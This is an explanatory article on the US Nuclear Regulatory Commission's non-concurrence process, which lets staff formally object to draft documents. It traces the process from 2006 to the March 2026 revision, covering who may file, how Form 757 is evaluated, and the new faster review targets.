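# The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Non-Concurrence Process for Staff Who Disagree with a Document

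## Concurrence at the NRC and the rules for withholding it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and oversees civilian nuclear facilities in the United States. Its staff issue their decisions as documents, and before a manager signs one, a series of colleagues record their agreement, which the agency calls concurrence. The non-concurrence process (NCP) is for employees who helped write or review a document but will not concur. The employee submits the objection on a form, and a senior manager must make sure someone considers it, normally before the document is issued. The NRC has run the process since November 2006 under successive versions of Management Directive 10.158, an internal rulebook that binds its staff, and changed it again in March 2026.

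### What the NRC decides on paper

Licences are the agency's best-known documents. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an article on the agency's new hearing rules, lists construction permits and operating licences for reactors, licence renewals and amendments, early site permits, permission to run an existing reactor at higher power, and approvals for uranium enrichment and low-level waste facilities. Inspectors write reports on operating plants. The agency also writes rules, which it publishes in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Staff write papers for the agency's leadership too, chiefly SECY papers, in which they inform the Commission (the agency's top body) or ask it for a decision.

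In early 2026, the NRC staff sent the Commission SECY-26-0014, which proposed revising the baseline inspection program for reactors, including the criteria for deciding whether an inspection issue is more than minor. In the body of the paper, the staff told the commissioners that a staff member had filed a non-concurrence about that screening. The Commission approved the proposal on 25 March 2026, and the acting secretary sent its decision to the head of the staff in a memorandum, *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). According to a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the Commission also gave the staff direction on revising the screening criteria.

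### What a concurrence attests

The general rules for moving a document through review are in the NRC's *Correspondence Management* (2016), Management Directive 3.57. In the November 2020 version of Management Directive 10.158, which contains the rules for withholding concurrence, the NRC (2020) explains what concurrence means. An employee who first objects to a document and later concurs is agreeing that its technical content in their area of responsibility is accurate, that its overall approach is appropriate, and that it is consistent with the agency's programs and policies in their area.

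A seismologist who concurs on a licence amendment vouches for its treatment of earthquakes and has no duty to check the fuel chemistry. But the NRC did not restrict the clause about the overall approach to the reviewer's own area, so a specialist has at least some grounds to object that a document is wrong as a whole even when its seismology is fine.

A reviewer concurs by initialing and dating the document's concurrence page, which has a table with a "block" for each reviewer's office, name and date. The first version of the directive (NRC, 2006) includes samples in which a fictional reviewer, A. Jones, writes "Non-Concur" under her initials, while the others only sign. A document may go to reviewers one at a time or to several at once, and the people it passes through make up the concurrence chain.

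The author is at the bottom of the concurrence chain. Reviewers come next, along with contributors who supply part of the text. They may belong to several offices and can include lawyers from the Office of the General Counsel, unless those lawyers are representing the agency in litigation over the same matter. The document signer is the employee responsible for the document's content and for signing it.

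The office directors, who run the headquarters offices, and the regional administrators, who run the regions, rank above the signer. They sign some documents themselves and send others up to the Executive Director for Operations (EDO), the most senior staff official, who reports to the Commission. Mike King was EDO when the NRC revised the process in March 2026. The Commission has five seats, all filled by that month according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), with Ho Nieh as chairman. Commissioners vote on SECY papers under procedures that the NRC (2026) reissued in August. They cannot file a non-concurrence, but when the EDO sends the Commission a document on which somebody has non-concurred, the EDO must enclose the non-concurrence form.

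The Differing Views Program manager, who has no fixed place in the chain, tracks non-concurrences, checks that the people filing them are eligible, and advises everyone else on the procedure. The Office of Enforcement is responsible for the directive.

Some of these titles may be changing. In February 2026 the NRC announced that it would regroup its work into three "business lines" (new reactors, operating reactors, and materials and waste), each combining licensing with inspection. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reported that the agency wanted to consolidate decision-making authority and to finish by the end of September. A reorganisation of this kind affects the NCP because it changes who sits one level above whom, which is how the directive determines who is in charge of a review.

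### Four ways to disagree

NRC employees can raise disagreements about the agency's work in four ways. The usual way is to talk informally with a supervisor and the people responsible for the document, and the NRC expects this to settle most disputes. Under the Open Door Policy, any employee or contractor can take "any work-related issue or concern" to an agency manager, according to an earlier version of the directive (NRC, 2014). A non-concurrence is a formal disagreement with a document that is still in the concurrence chain, and normally only people with a part in that document can file one. A differing professional opinion (DPO) is a formal challenge to a position the agency has already established, and the NRC handles it under a separate directive, 10.159.

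Until the signer signs the document, an employee's formal route for disagreeing with it is a non-concurrence. After that, it is a differing professional opinion (DPO). An employee whose non-concurrence fails can raise the same point in a DPO once the document is issued.

Under the 2020 directive, a non-concurrence goes roughly as follows. The employee first tries informal discussion, then tells their supervisor and the document signer that they intend to object, and sets out the reasons and any proposed alternative on NRC Form 757. The program manager screens the form and may try to broker a quick settlement, which the NRC calls rapid resolution. The supervisor reads the objection and can add comments. A senior executive, normally one level above the document signer, then becomes the NCP approver and picks a coordinator to run the review. If the employee has asked for a written answer, the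 coordinator drafts one. The form goes to everyone in the concurrence chain, and those who have already concurred may withdraw their concurrence. Once the approver signs the form, the document signer can sign the document, with or without changes.

The employee cannot stop the document at any point in this sequence. The NRC describes the process as a communication tool whose purpose is to "inform management decisions." According to the agency's outline of the steps, the approver's signature on the form means that the approver has reviewed the non-concurrence, not that the approver agrees with it. An employee who still objects at the end must carry out any assigned work that follows from the decision.

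A non-concurrence cannot block a document, but it gets the objection reviewed and can delay the signing. The signer must wait until the review is complete, except in what the NRC calls a "rare circumstance", when the signer must coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement before signing. The 2026 revision was aimed mostly at this delay.

### From interim policy to directive, 2006 to 2020

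Before 2006, NRC offices seem to have handled objections differently. The agency's first directive on non-concurrence does not describe the older practices, but it lists "a uniform approach to processing non-concurrences" among its objectives and promises "agency-wide instructions", which suggests that there was no common procedure before it. The directive also cites a memorandum of 30 June 2006, issued shortly before the common procedure was introduced, under which staff papers for the Commission should include any significant differing opinions.

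That procedure took effect on 29 November 2006 as an interim policy. Luis Reyes, then the EDO, issued it in a memo that the NRC released to the public the following February (Reyes, 2007, *Issuance of Draft Management Directive 10.158 "NRC Non-Concurrence Process" as Interim Policy*). It was simpler than today's process. A "document sponsor", the manager or team leader who controlled changes to the draft, reviewed the objection and proposed what to do about it. The document signer then made the final decision.

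A fairly obvious weakness of the process was that the first person to judge an objection was also in charge of the disputed document. The NRC partly allowed for this by having a higher-level manager do the final review in two cases. If the sponsor and the signer were the same person, the review moved up to the next level of management. If the signer was not a member of the Senior Executive Service (the government's corps of top career managers), it moved up to the first manager who was.

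The interim policy lasted more than seven years, until Mark Satorius, a later EDO, approved the final directive on 14 March 2014. An NCP approver and an NCP coordinator took over the review from the document sponsor. The agency also defined the job of a program manager for the process, revised Form 757 and gave every non-concurrence a tracking number so that someone outside the office concerned would know the case existed. The NRC attributed the changes to experience with the interim policy, employee feedback and an audit by its Inspector General.

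George Wilson, director of the Office of Enforcement, approved the next version on 17 November 2020. This time the NRC cited staff surveys, comments from people who had used the process, an internal project to improve the program, and a June 2018 study of reprisal. Under the new version, the approver was the senior executive above the document signer in the same line of management. The version also introduced rapid resolution and set out what a signer must do when a document cannot wait for the review to finish.

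The 2020 version also relaxed a secrecy rule. In 2014 the NRC told employees not to discuss the specifics of a non-concurrence outside the agency. From 2020 they could discuss an open case in detail before the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advises the Commission, even in a public session, if they coordinated with their managers first.

None of the three versions set a time limit for finishing a review. The pace depended on the document's due date, which managers were supposed to move if the objection needed more time. The NRC qualified this duty slightly over the years. In 2014 managers were to adjust schedules "as necessary", and in 2020 "as necessary and to the extent possible".

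### The revision of 6 March 2026

The NRC rolled out a revision of the whole Differing Views Program on 6 March 2026. Little public information about it is available. The main account, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) in the American Nuclear Society's magazine Nuclear News, relies heavily on an interview with King. The two formal routes remain separate and keep their names. Staff still use a non-concurrence to contest a position under review and a DPO to contest one the agency has established.

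The biggest change is in how quickly the NRC aims to resolve disagreements. Non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days, and the agency now aims to finish them in 11 to 15, depending on the significance of the issue. For DPOs, the goal has dropped from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Because the agency did not always meet the old DPO goal, meeting the new one would require a larger cut in actual processing time than the two goals suggest.

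Nuclear News reported four changes in working method or resources behind the new targets, though one is really a consequence of another:

- A new screening tool ranks each case by safety significance as it comes in.
- The more significant the issue, the more resources the agency puts into it.
- The NRC checks whether it has already addressed the same issue and, if so, spends no new resources on it.
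- Staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. Previously they did this on top of their normal jobs, which King's agency now regards as a major source of delay.

King said that the NRC had piloted the new process on two non-concurrences and finished both well within the new timelines. They took an average of 7.5 business days, about 87 percent below the historical figure. Two cases are very little evidence, especially since the article gives neither their subjects nor their outcomes, and a simple dispute will finish quickly under almost any rules. The article doesn't mention a pilot for DPOs, where the planned reduction is larger. The pilots suggest that a non-concurrence can be fast when people work on it full time, but they don't show whether a hard one would get the same quality of review in three weeks as it used to get in twelve.

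King argued mainly that the time spent on a disagreement should match its importance. He said the program handles about ten cases a year or fewer, out of thousands of NRC decisions, but those few can badly delay a project, and many have modest safety significance. "We don't want to spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important," he told Nuclear News. He also said that open disagreement is part of safety culture and leads to better decisions, and that the faster process would be no less thorough.

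In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed the deployment of new reactors, Congress also instructed the NRC to improve its oversight and inspections (section 507, according to Morgan Lewis). This included updating the "Differing Professional Views or Opinions process" so that any effect on decisions and schedules would be "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". The passage Nuclear News quotes from the act names only the DPO process. Applying the same principle to non-concurrences may be sensible, but on that wording it looks like the NRC's extension of the instruction.

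Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", which President Trump issued in May 2025, is broader. As the NRC quotes it, the order makes it part of the agency's mission to facilitate nuclear power "while ensuring reactor safety", and directs the agency to weigh the benefits of more nuclear power alongside safety, health and the environment. POWER reported that the order also sets deadlines for licensing decisions of 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals, and enforces them by limiting the fees the NRC can recover.

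A non-concurrence that takes 59 business days, or nearly 12 weeks, uses about 15 percent of the schedule under an 18-month cap and 23 percent under a 12-month cap. The delay also comes late, because an employee cannot start the process until the finished package is out for concurrence. Not all of that time is necessarily lost, since the 2020 rules let the approver allow the rest of the concurrence to proceed during the review. Still, a manager facing a deadline that looks statutory has an obvious reason to prefer the 11-day version.

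The idea of matching effort to safety significance predates 2026. The 2020 directive named safety significance as one of four considerations for the pace of a review, along with the need for prompt action, the complexity of the issue and the other work of the people involved. In October 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that promotes advanced reactors, urged the NRC to "continue to scale" its responses to both kinds of objection according to safety significance. It also wanted faster DPOs and ways to resolve them without escalation. In 2026, the NRC made the ranking a formal step at the start and attached numbers of days to it.

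Ranking an issue's significance first can prejudge the dispute, because an employee who files a non-concurrence may well believe that management has underrated the danger. If the screener shares management's view, the objection gets a smaller review because of the judgment it challenges. The non-concurrence on SECY-26-0014 concerned a related problem, the criteria for when an inspection issue is more than minor. A good screening tool could include a safeguard, such as letting the employee contest the ranking, but Nuclear News describes none and does not identify who applies the tool.

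It is unclear how much of the 2020 procedure is still in force. The November 2020 text appears to be the latest publicly available version of Management Directive 10.158, and no known published directive or NRC announcement gives the details of the March revision. The old text may no longer govern every step, because the NRC can change policy between editions through a "Yellow Announcement". In August 2025, the NRC (2025) was still directing readers of its management directives to an index of these announcements. The 2020 directive links to a copy of that index on the agency's internal site.

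| Rule in the 2020 directive | Position after 6 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Non-concurrences concern drafts, DPOs concern established positions | Kept, under the same names |
| Staff try informal discussion first | Kept as the encouraged first step |
| No time limit; the document's due date sets the pace | Replaced by a target of 11 to 15 business days |
| The pace of a review depends partly on participants' other work | Replaced; assigned staff work only on the case |
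| The program manager screens for eligibility | Screening for safety significance and duplication added; eligibility rules unconfirmed |
| The employee normally files the form within 5 business days of giving notice | Unconfirmed |
| The program manager may attempt rapid resolution | Unconfirmed |
| A senior executive above the document signer approves the answer | Unconfirmed |
| Form 757 holds the objection, the supervisor's comments and the evaluation | Unconfirmed |
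| The signer waits for the review, with rare exceptions | Unconfirmed |
| Management decides on public release of the form if the employee asks | Unconfirmed |

Most of the 2020 steps probably survive on a much shorter timetable, although this is unconfirmed. King presented the revision as a matter of speed and priorities, and Nuclear News reported no change to the deciding officials, the form or the rules on publication.

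The rule that the signer must wait for the review is the least certain of them. The 15 business days are a target rather than a deadline, and the NRC has not publicly explained what happens if the review takes longer. If the signer may then go ahead, the revision not only shortened the wait but also removed the main practical protection that the old process gave objectors.

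## Who can file a non-concurrence and how

Under the handbook to the 2020 directive, an employee can file a non-concurrence on a document in formal concurrence if the employee wrote it, has a block on its concurrence page, or was assigned to supply some of its content or to review it. An author may want to file one because a draft can change a good deal as it moves up the management chain, and the author may disagree with the revised version.

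The NRC sets no minimum for how serious the disagreement must be. It doesn't have to be technical, since administrative staff can file, as can anyone with a role in an administrative document. Other agencies have been stricter. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review written for the NRC's Office of Enforcement that covered both formal routes, cited the air traffic arm of the Federal Aviation Administration. Staff there could non-concur only on management directives, and only over "serious operational or legal concerns" or substantive flaws in the process. The NRC's senior managers largely agreed that they wanted no such limits.

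### Excluded people and subjects

Commissioners, contractors, and staff in confidential or policymaking posts cannot file a non-concurrence, whatever their role in the document. Neither can members of boards and advisory committees that report directly to the Commission or come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Agency lawyers are barred only from filing on documents about a dispute in which they represent the agency.

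The exclusion of contractors probably matters most in practice because, as Nuclear News noted, the agency relies on them as well as on employees for technical expertise. In its 2023 directive on DPOs, the NRC expects both contractors and employees to discuss differing views with their supervisors. But a contractor whose calculation is used in a licence review has no right to non-concur on it.

The NRC also excludes certain subjects from the process, including personnel matters such as promotions, discipline and security clearances. The agency treats reorganisations as personnel matters, so an employee who thought the 2026 regrouping into business lines would weaken inspections probably could not have used a non-concurrence to object.

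The process also excludes issues subject to collective bargaining, though this exclusion may now apply to few issues. In August 2025 the NRC removed references to its collective bargaining agreement from the directive on its management directives system, citing an executive order on exclusions from federal labor-management programs.

Allegations of fraud, waste, misconduct, retaliation or mismanagement go to the Inspector General. If an employee includes allegations of wrongdoing on the form, the program manager forwards them and asks the employee to rewrite the form before screening continues. It can be hard to separate an objection to a document from an allegation of wrongdoing. For example, a reviewer who thinks managers cut an analysis short to meet a deadline is objecting to the document and also, more or less, alleging mismanagement. The safest course is to describe what the analysis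 lacks without mentioning the managers.

### Admission at management's discretion

An employee with none of the four roles can ask their supervisor, the document signer, another manager in the same organisation or the program manager for permission to file. The employee must believe they have specific information that would improve the decision and that filing would be in the agency's interest. The signer can also invite someone who has already disagreed informally to file, if resolving the disagreement now seems more efficient than handling a formal challenge after the decision is issued.

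The 2014 rules also gave a right to file to employees who would be expected to review or contribute to a document as part of their normal duties, such as someone standing in for an absent colleague. Under those rules, signers "should" admit an employee with specific useful information, and they could add anyone to the concurrence list for that purpose. The 2020 text contains none of these provisions, and the agency did not mention their removal in its summary of the changes.

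This is odd, because Harrison had found wide agreement among the people interviewed in 2018 that entry to the process should not become more restrictive. The practical loss may be small. A stand-in seismologist who is assigned to review the draft can file on that basis. Staff who should have received the draft but didn't are the ones who lose out.

### Talking first, then giving notice

Before filing, the employee has to discuss the disagreement informally, starting with their own supervisor. The NRC made this a precondition without exceptions in 2014, then in 2020 added an exception for "extenuating circumstances", which it did not define. Whoever is responsible for producing and issuing the document must look for solutions that would make a non-concurrence unnecessary.

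The rule exists mostly because an informal settlement is quicker and takes fewer people. Under its own principles, the NRC should choose the effective option that uses the fewest resources. Nobody knows how many disagreements end this way, and Harrison considered the number impossible to measure.

The rule is hard on an employee who doesn't trust their supervisor, because they have to tell the supervisor about the objection before it has a form or tracking number and before anyone outside the office knows about it. The exception might cover this case, but the employee cannot be sure of that in advance.

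If discussion does not resolve the disagreement, the employee must tell the supervisor and the document signer as soon as they decide to file. The goal is to submit the completed form within five business days of that notice, but the employee and supervisor can agree on a different period, taking the employee's workload into account and consulting the signer. The employee can write the objection during working hours, and the supervisor decides how much administrative help to provide.

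Five days may be plenty for an author who has been arguing the point for months, but it is much tighter for a reviewer who has just received the draft. In 2014 the NRC told supervisors to recognise that some employees get their first chance to formulate their concerns clearly when the document reaches them for review or concurrence. The 2020 text doesn't include this instruction, though it says the time allowed should be reasonable.

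### What goes in Section A

In Section A of Form 757, the employee identifies the document and explains their reasons for disagreeing, the potential effect on the agency's mission and any alternatives they propose. The NRC wants employees to keep this short and include only what someone needs to make or support a decision. Several employees with the same reasons can share a form, but those with different reasons or alternatives should file separately.

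The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page* (2019), an edition of Form 757 from before the current directive, recommends that employees tie a concern's effect on the agency's mission to the goals in its strategic plan. An employee might argue that the document raises the risk of a significant release of radioactive material or of an accidental disclosure of classified information. They might also argue that the agency is departing from its principles of independence, openness, efficiency, clarity and reliability in a way that could affect its work. This last option lets staff object to how the agency reached a position even if they cannot point to a particular physical danger.

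Harrison wanted to go further and have employees rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and list the expertise needed to resolve it. The 2020 handbook has no such ratings. They would be more useful now that the agency ranks cases by safety significance at the start, because an employee who disagreed with the agency's ranking could point to their own rating.

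The employee should avoid naming people in the reasons. Titles and organisations are acceptable, although a manager's title will often identify the manager. The rule's stated purpose is to avoid a chilling effect, a reasonable perception that the agency discourages, suppresses or punishes raising concerns. The employee should also avoid derogatory or unprofessional language. Both rules help keep the argument on the document.

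### The two boxes

In Section A, the employee also ticks boxes to say whether they want a written evaluation and whether they want management to consider releasing the form to the public.

If the employee asks for a written evaluation, the supervisor must promptly complete Section B, and management must respond to the objection in Section C. If the employee doesn't ask for one, the agency must still consider the objection. The supervisor must read it, tell the document signer what they think of it, and sign the form. The NCP approver must also sign, but neither has to give the employee written comments. This option may suit a reviewer who wants the disagreement on record without making much work for colleagues. An employee who asks for a written evaluation can withdraw the request during the review, and management then doesn't have to finish the evaluation.

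An employee who ticks yes to public release on the NRC's 2019 form is asking management "to determine whether public release" is appropriate, with or without redactions. At the end of the process, the NCP coordinator checks that the employee still wants this, and management then decides whether to release the form. If the employee ticks no, the form stays non-public, although other NRC staff can normally read it.

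An employee who hopes the public will read their objection should also request a written evaluation. Under the NRC's record-keeping rules, a form without that request goes into ADAMS, the agency's document system, as a non-public record. The rules provide for a release decision only if the employee requested the evaluation.

### Screening and rapid resolution

The employee signs Section A and sends it to the program manager, who checks that it is complete and the employee is eligible. If the program manager accepts the case, it gets a tracking number and is listed on an internal website. One form from October 2019, filed in the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, has the number NCP-2019-006, which suggests it was the sixth case of that year.

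If the program manager rejects the form, the employee gets a written explanation and, where possible, a suggestion of where else to take the matter. The employee can appeal to the director of the Office of Enforcement. The director's review is not very independent, because the program manager works in that office. The handbook sets no deadline for the appeal and no further standard for deciding it, which could matter to the employee if the document is about to be signed.

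Harrison proposed also checking that the document contains the decision the employee is contesting, rather than just referring to it. Without this check, the agency may start a non-concurrence and then find that the dispute belongs in the DPO program. Some people interviewed for the 2018 review said the Office of Enforcement had accepted issues that belonged in other programs, but Harrison did not know how often this had happened. The NRC did not add the check to the 2020 handbook, although a program manager could presumably still make it.

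During screening, the program manager may also attempt rapid resolution. The manager reads the objection, talks to the people involved and often arranges a meeting between the employee and the decisionmaker, whom the NRC defines as the NCP approver. The director of the Office of Enforcement, technical experts and agency lawyers may attend. If the employee and the approver agree on a way forward and the employee withdraws the form, the case closes. If they don't agree, the formal process continues.

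Only the employee can withdraw an objection, so rapid resolution cannot formally shut one out. It also lets the employee meet a senior executive early, which might take weeks in an ordinary dispute. But a meeting with that executive, the director of enforcement and one or two lawyers could put a lot of pressure on a junior engineer to settle.

Harrison had recommended that the Office of Enforcement step in when it learned that a filing was imminent, and consider bringing in a mediator or an ombudsman, whose job is to help resolve conflicts. NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer had ombudsmen. Under the 2020 handbook, the program manager takes on that role after the employee has filed. The later timing helps the employee, because the objection is already in writing before the bargaining starts.

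### The supervisor's comments in Section B

The employee's immediate supervisor completes Section B. The supervisor's comments are most useful when the dispute crosses office boundaries, since the document signer may know little about the employee's field. They are the supervisor's own opinions and do not commit the agency. On the NRC's 2019 form, a supervisor could instead record that they had no comments.

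A supervisor who agrees with the employee can also non-concur, and can give the reasons in Section B without filing a separate form. This is probably the most valuable thing a sympathetic supervisor can do, because one engineer's objection is harder to treat as a personal disagreement once the engineer's boss has joined it.

The supervisor must sign to confirm that they have read and considered the objection, whether or not they agree with it. They then send the form to the signer, the approver, the employee, the program manager and everyone else on concurrence. This informs colleagues who might otherwise have signed the document without knowing about the objection.

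### Removal from concurrence

An employee who disagrees with a document can ask to be taken off the concurrence list instead of filing a non-concurrence. The NRC recognises a right not to concur and treats the non-concurrence process as voluntary. But removal from the list doesn't count as a non-concurrence and doesn't start that process. The employee must still do any work on the document that their managers assign.

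The supervisor must make sure the remaining concurrences are adequate for the subject matter, which could mean finding another seismologist. The supervisor must also tell the signer and the others on concurrence about the disagreement before the document goes out. In 2014 the supervisor had to share only "important concerns", but in 2020 the NRC extended the requirement to any differing views behind the request.

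The supervisor does not have to put any of this in writing. There is no form, tracking number or written answer. The employee's block should disappear from the official record copy, so it would look to a later reader as if everyone had agreed to the document.

Removal may still appeal to an employee who wants to avoid a dispute, and to a manager who wants to keep to a schedule. An employee who drops a non-concurrence after the program manager has accepted it must either concur or ask for removal.

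Managers may not remove someone from the concurrence list to prevent a non-concurrence. Intent is hard to prove because a manager can usually point to workload or a change of assignment. Even without proof, as the eligibility rules are worded, an author, contributor or assigned reviewer who is removed from the list can still file because of their role.

The larger gap is that the ban protects only people who were already on the list. A manager who expects a specialist to object could assign a more agreeable one from the start. The NRC forbids discouraging staff from using the process, which might cover a blatant case, but it has no specific rule against choosing reviewers this way.

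### The limits of filing by role and only after routing

Managers have considerable control over who can file a non-concurrence, because they assign the work that makes staff eligible. Suppose an inspector knows that a type of pump keeps failing, and the agency is about to approve a licence amendment that relies on it. If the inspector has no assigned role in that document, they can only raise the concern informally, ask managers for permission to file a non-concurrence, or wait until the amendment is approved and file a DPO.

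It is reasonable to restrict filing to people with a role in the document, since they usually know the most about it and an open right to file could let staff hold up decisions far outside their expertise. We can't easily tell how many good objections the restriction keeps out, because people who never file leave little trace. Managers can choose to admit other employees, but this is a weak remedy when those managers may be the ones who left the employee out. Giving the program manager the right to admit such an employee over a manager's objection would fix much of this with few drawbacks.

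Tying eligibility to an employee's role also makes anonymity impractical. NASA let staff submit differing views anonymously, but Harrison concluded that this would not apply to non-concurrences. That seems right, because the form goes to everyone on concurrence and only a few people could have written it. An employee afraid of being identified can file an anonymous DPO later, but by then the agency will already have made its decision.

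The rule that nobody can file until the formal package is out for concurrence also has a drawback. By then, the author and several managers have usually settled on an approach, and the signer has a due date. A change of method that would have been easy at the outline stage may require redoing the analysis. The employee could have raised the point earlier, but nobody would have had to answer it in writing.

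Waiting until concurrence to file gives everyone a definite text to argue about, and some early disagreements disappear as a draft improves. The wait is probably worthwhile for routine documents, but it seems less so for a large safety review in which the important choices come months before concurrence. In such a review, letting staff file earlier, when the team picks its method, could save time and improve the decision.

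The faster timetable of 2026 makes the late start a bigger problem. If the five-day filing goal is kept and counts toward the new target of 11 to 15 business days, writing the objection could take between a third and almost half of that time. A specialist from another office who is seeing the draft for the first time would have to identify what is wrong with it, try to resolve the matter informally and write up an alternative, either just before that period starts or after it has begun.

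## How management evaluates a non-concurrence and signs the document

After the supervisor signs Section B, the form goes to the NCP approver. The remaining steps, up to the signing of the document, are described here as they appear in the 2020 handbook. The March 2026 revision may have changed them.

### The NCP approver

The approver, normally the senior executive above the signer, oversees the review, approves the written answer, keeps the records and makes sure any follow-up work gets done. If that executive is also the objecting employee's immediate supervisor, the role passes to the next executive up. The signer still signs the document but adds the approver to the concurrence chain, so the approver both judges the objection and concurs on the document.

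Under the 2014 directive, the person signing a document normally also oversaw the review of any non-concurrence on it. For example, an executive about to sign a licence amendment would oversee the review of an objection to it.

| Situation | Approver under the 2014 directive | Approver under the 2020 directive |
|---|---|---|
| The signer is a senior executive | The signer | The senior executive above the signer |
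| The signer is a senior executive and the employee's own supervisor | The next senior executive up | The senior executive above the signer |
| The signer ranks below the Senior Executive Service | The first senior executive above the signer | The senior executive above the signer |
| The senior executive above the signer is the employee's own supervisor | No special rule | The next senior executive up |
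| The signer is the EDO | The lead office director | The lead office director or regional administrator, unless the EDO assigns a deputy |

So the 2020 change mattered mainly for documents that senior executives sign. When a lower-ranking manager signed, the approver was already someone higher up.

The NRC listed the change in its summary of the revision but gave no specific reason for it. The most likely reason is that people don't trust someone who is about to sign a document to judge objections to it. Harrison had sorted more than 400 concerns about the two formal routes into 24 categories, including "Independence" and "Objectivity", but none of his 20 recommendations would have moved the approver up a level. The idea may have come from the 2018 study of reprisal, which the NRC also cited as a source for the revision. In a 2019 report to Congress, the NRC said the EDO had decided to act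 on seven of that study's nine recommendations.

When the Executive Director for Operations (EDO) signs the document, the usual order of rank is reversed. Nobody on the staff outranks the EDO, so the approver is a subordinate, usually the head of the office leading the work on the document, who has about as much stake in it as anyone. The EDO receives the finished evaluation with the document package and reads it. The EDO can also talk to the people involved before either signing or sending the package back.

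### The coordinator and the duty of neutrality

The approver picks an employee to be the NCP coordinator or does the job personally. The coordinator has to run the review "in a neutral, facilitative manner", keep the objecting employee informed, include the employee in further discussions when warranted, and draft the written answer. The coordinator should also understand the subject well enough to organise a meaningful response.

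The NRC does not define neutrality further. The handbook does not bar an approver from choosing a coordinator who wrote part of the document or has already concurred on it. The coordinator is also supposed to reach "alignment" with the approver and the others on concurrence, then write the rationale for the agency's position. A conscientious coordinator can represent the employee's argument fairly but is still drafting management's answer. If the approver acts as coordinator, the same person gathers the arguments, writes the answer and approves it.

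In 2014 the NRC said that an approver might choose a coordinator from another organisation for their expertise. In its example, someone from the security office might coordinate if a notice from the reactor office drew an objection about security. The approver could also ask other offices for help, consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, or bring in experts from outside the agency for highly complex issues.

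The 2020 handbook contains none of these suggestions. The NRC may have cut them just to shorten the text, since Harrison had recommended simplifying the directive. Approvers can presumably still get outside help, because the coordinator must keep the employee informed when someone seeks "outside input". But an employee who wants an outside expert can no longer cite a passage recommending one.

### Agreeing on a summary of the issues

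The coordinator starts the written evaluation by drafting a summary of the issues and sending it to the employee, who marks it up and returns it. Once they agree on the wording, the coordinator enters the summary and the date of the agreement in Section C of the form.

The summary determines what management has to answer. Suppose a seismologist objects that a licence amendment relies on outdated earthquake data and that nobody therefore knows the plant's real safety margin. If the summary includes only the employee's preference for newer data, management can reply that the existing data meet the agency's requirements without discussing the margin. The seismologist can correct the summary in the markup.

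The agreement also limits the employee, who must raise any issue outside the summary informally or in a new non-concurrence. This keeps the dispute from growing, but it is awkward for an employee who discovers a related error halfway through. The NRC sets out no procedure for cases where the coordinator and the employee can't agree on the summary. The program manager, who is available to answer questions about the process, would probably have to help.

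### Section C, the written evaluation

Under the 2020 text, the coordinator must consider the employee's and supervisor's views before recommending any action. In the 2014 text, the coordinator considered them before "deciding" what to do. The 2020 wording makes it clearer that the coordinator advises and the approver decides.

The coordinator then consults the approver, the others on concurrence and anyone else with an interest, and writes the evaluation in Section C. The evaluation covers how the agency assessed the objection, what it did in response and why it holds its position. If the agency changed nothing, the coordinator should record why. The evaluation should have "enough detail that an independent reader can understand the basis for the decision". If the assessment changes later, the coordinator revises the text.

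An evaluation can meet that standard for clarity and still be wrong, but the standard makes a bad decision harder to defend. In the seismologist's case, management would have to explain in writing why the older data are good enough, and another seismologist could check the explanation. An employee who did not ask for a written evaluation gives up most of this protection.

If the employee leaves the NRC before the review ends, the review continues. The coordinator then works from what the employee wrote on the form, so it helps if the form is clear.

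### Suspending concurrence or letting it continue

The approver decides whether the rest of the concurrence continues during a written evaluation. If the issue is of general interest, management may suspend concurrence until the coordinator has drafted a proposed answer, then recirculate the package with the form included.

In 2014 the NRC linked the parallel option to issues "of limited interest to other reviewers". The 2020 handbook has no such condition, so an approver may choose this option to save time even when the objection concerns everyone on the list. Colleagues then have to decide whether to concur after seeing the objection and the supervisor's comments but before seeing management's answer.

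Whichever option the approver chooses, the package, with Sections A, B and C complete, must go back to everyone on concurrence. People who have already concurred don't need to concur again unless the document has changed substantively, but they may withdraw their concurrence and ask for more discussion.

Staff who have already concurred can reconsider after reading the non-concurrence form, which is one of the better parts of the process's design. For example, a structural engineer in another division may have concurred because the earthquake figures looked settled, and can decide after reading the form that they weren't.

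The process depends on people rereading a document they thought they had finished, since anyone who does nothing still counts as having concurred. The NRC makes every employee responsible for reading the non-concurrence form, though a busy reviewer may only skim it.

Withdrawing a concurrence does not stop the document either. The colleague can ask for a discussion, but the handbook has no procedure if the discussion fails. A colleague listed on the concurrence page could presumably file a separate non-concurrence, which would at least require management to consider a second objection.

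### The decision and the five outcomes

The approver reviews all the information and can talk to the employee or anyone else involved. The approver may send Section C back to the coordinator for more work and may ask for changes to the document.

Under the handbook, the approver makes "a final decision on the subject document and the non-concurrence", while the signer is responsible for the document's content. The NRC does not explain what happens if the two disagree, so it is not entirely clear which of them has final authority over the document. Since the approver is normally above the signer in the same line of management, the signer would probably defer.

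If management has changed the document, the employee should get to see the new version before anyone records the outcome. The employee can then concur or continue to object, without having to file again. The coordinator ticks one of five outcomes on the cover sheet:

- The employee concurred.
- The employee continued to non-concur.
- The employee agreed with some of the changes but continued to non-concur.
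- The employee asked to discontinue the process.
- The agency withdrew the document.

The NRC added the last of these in 2020. None of the five shows whether management thought the employee was right. An employee may still object to a document that the objection greatly improved, or may concur because of a good explanation even though the document hasn't changed. Counting how many employees "concurred" would therefore be a poor measure of whether non-concurrences work. Harrison wanted the agency to track which cases "made a positive difference". That would be more useful, although someone would have to judge what counts as a difference.

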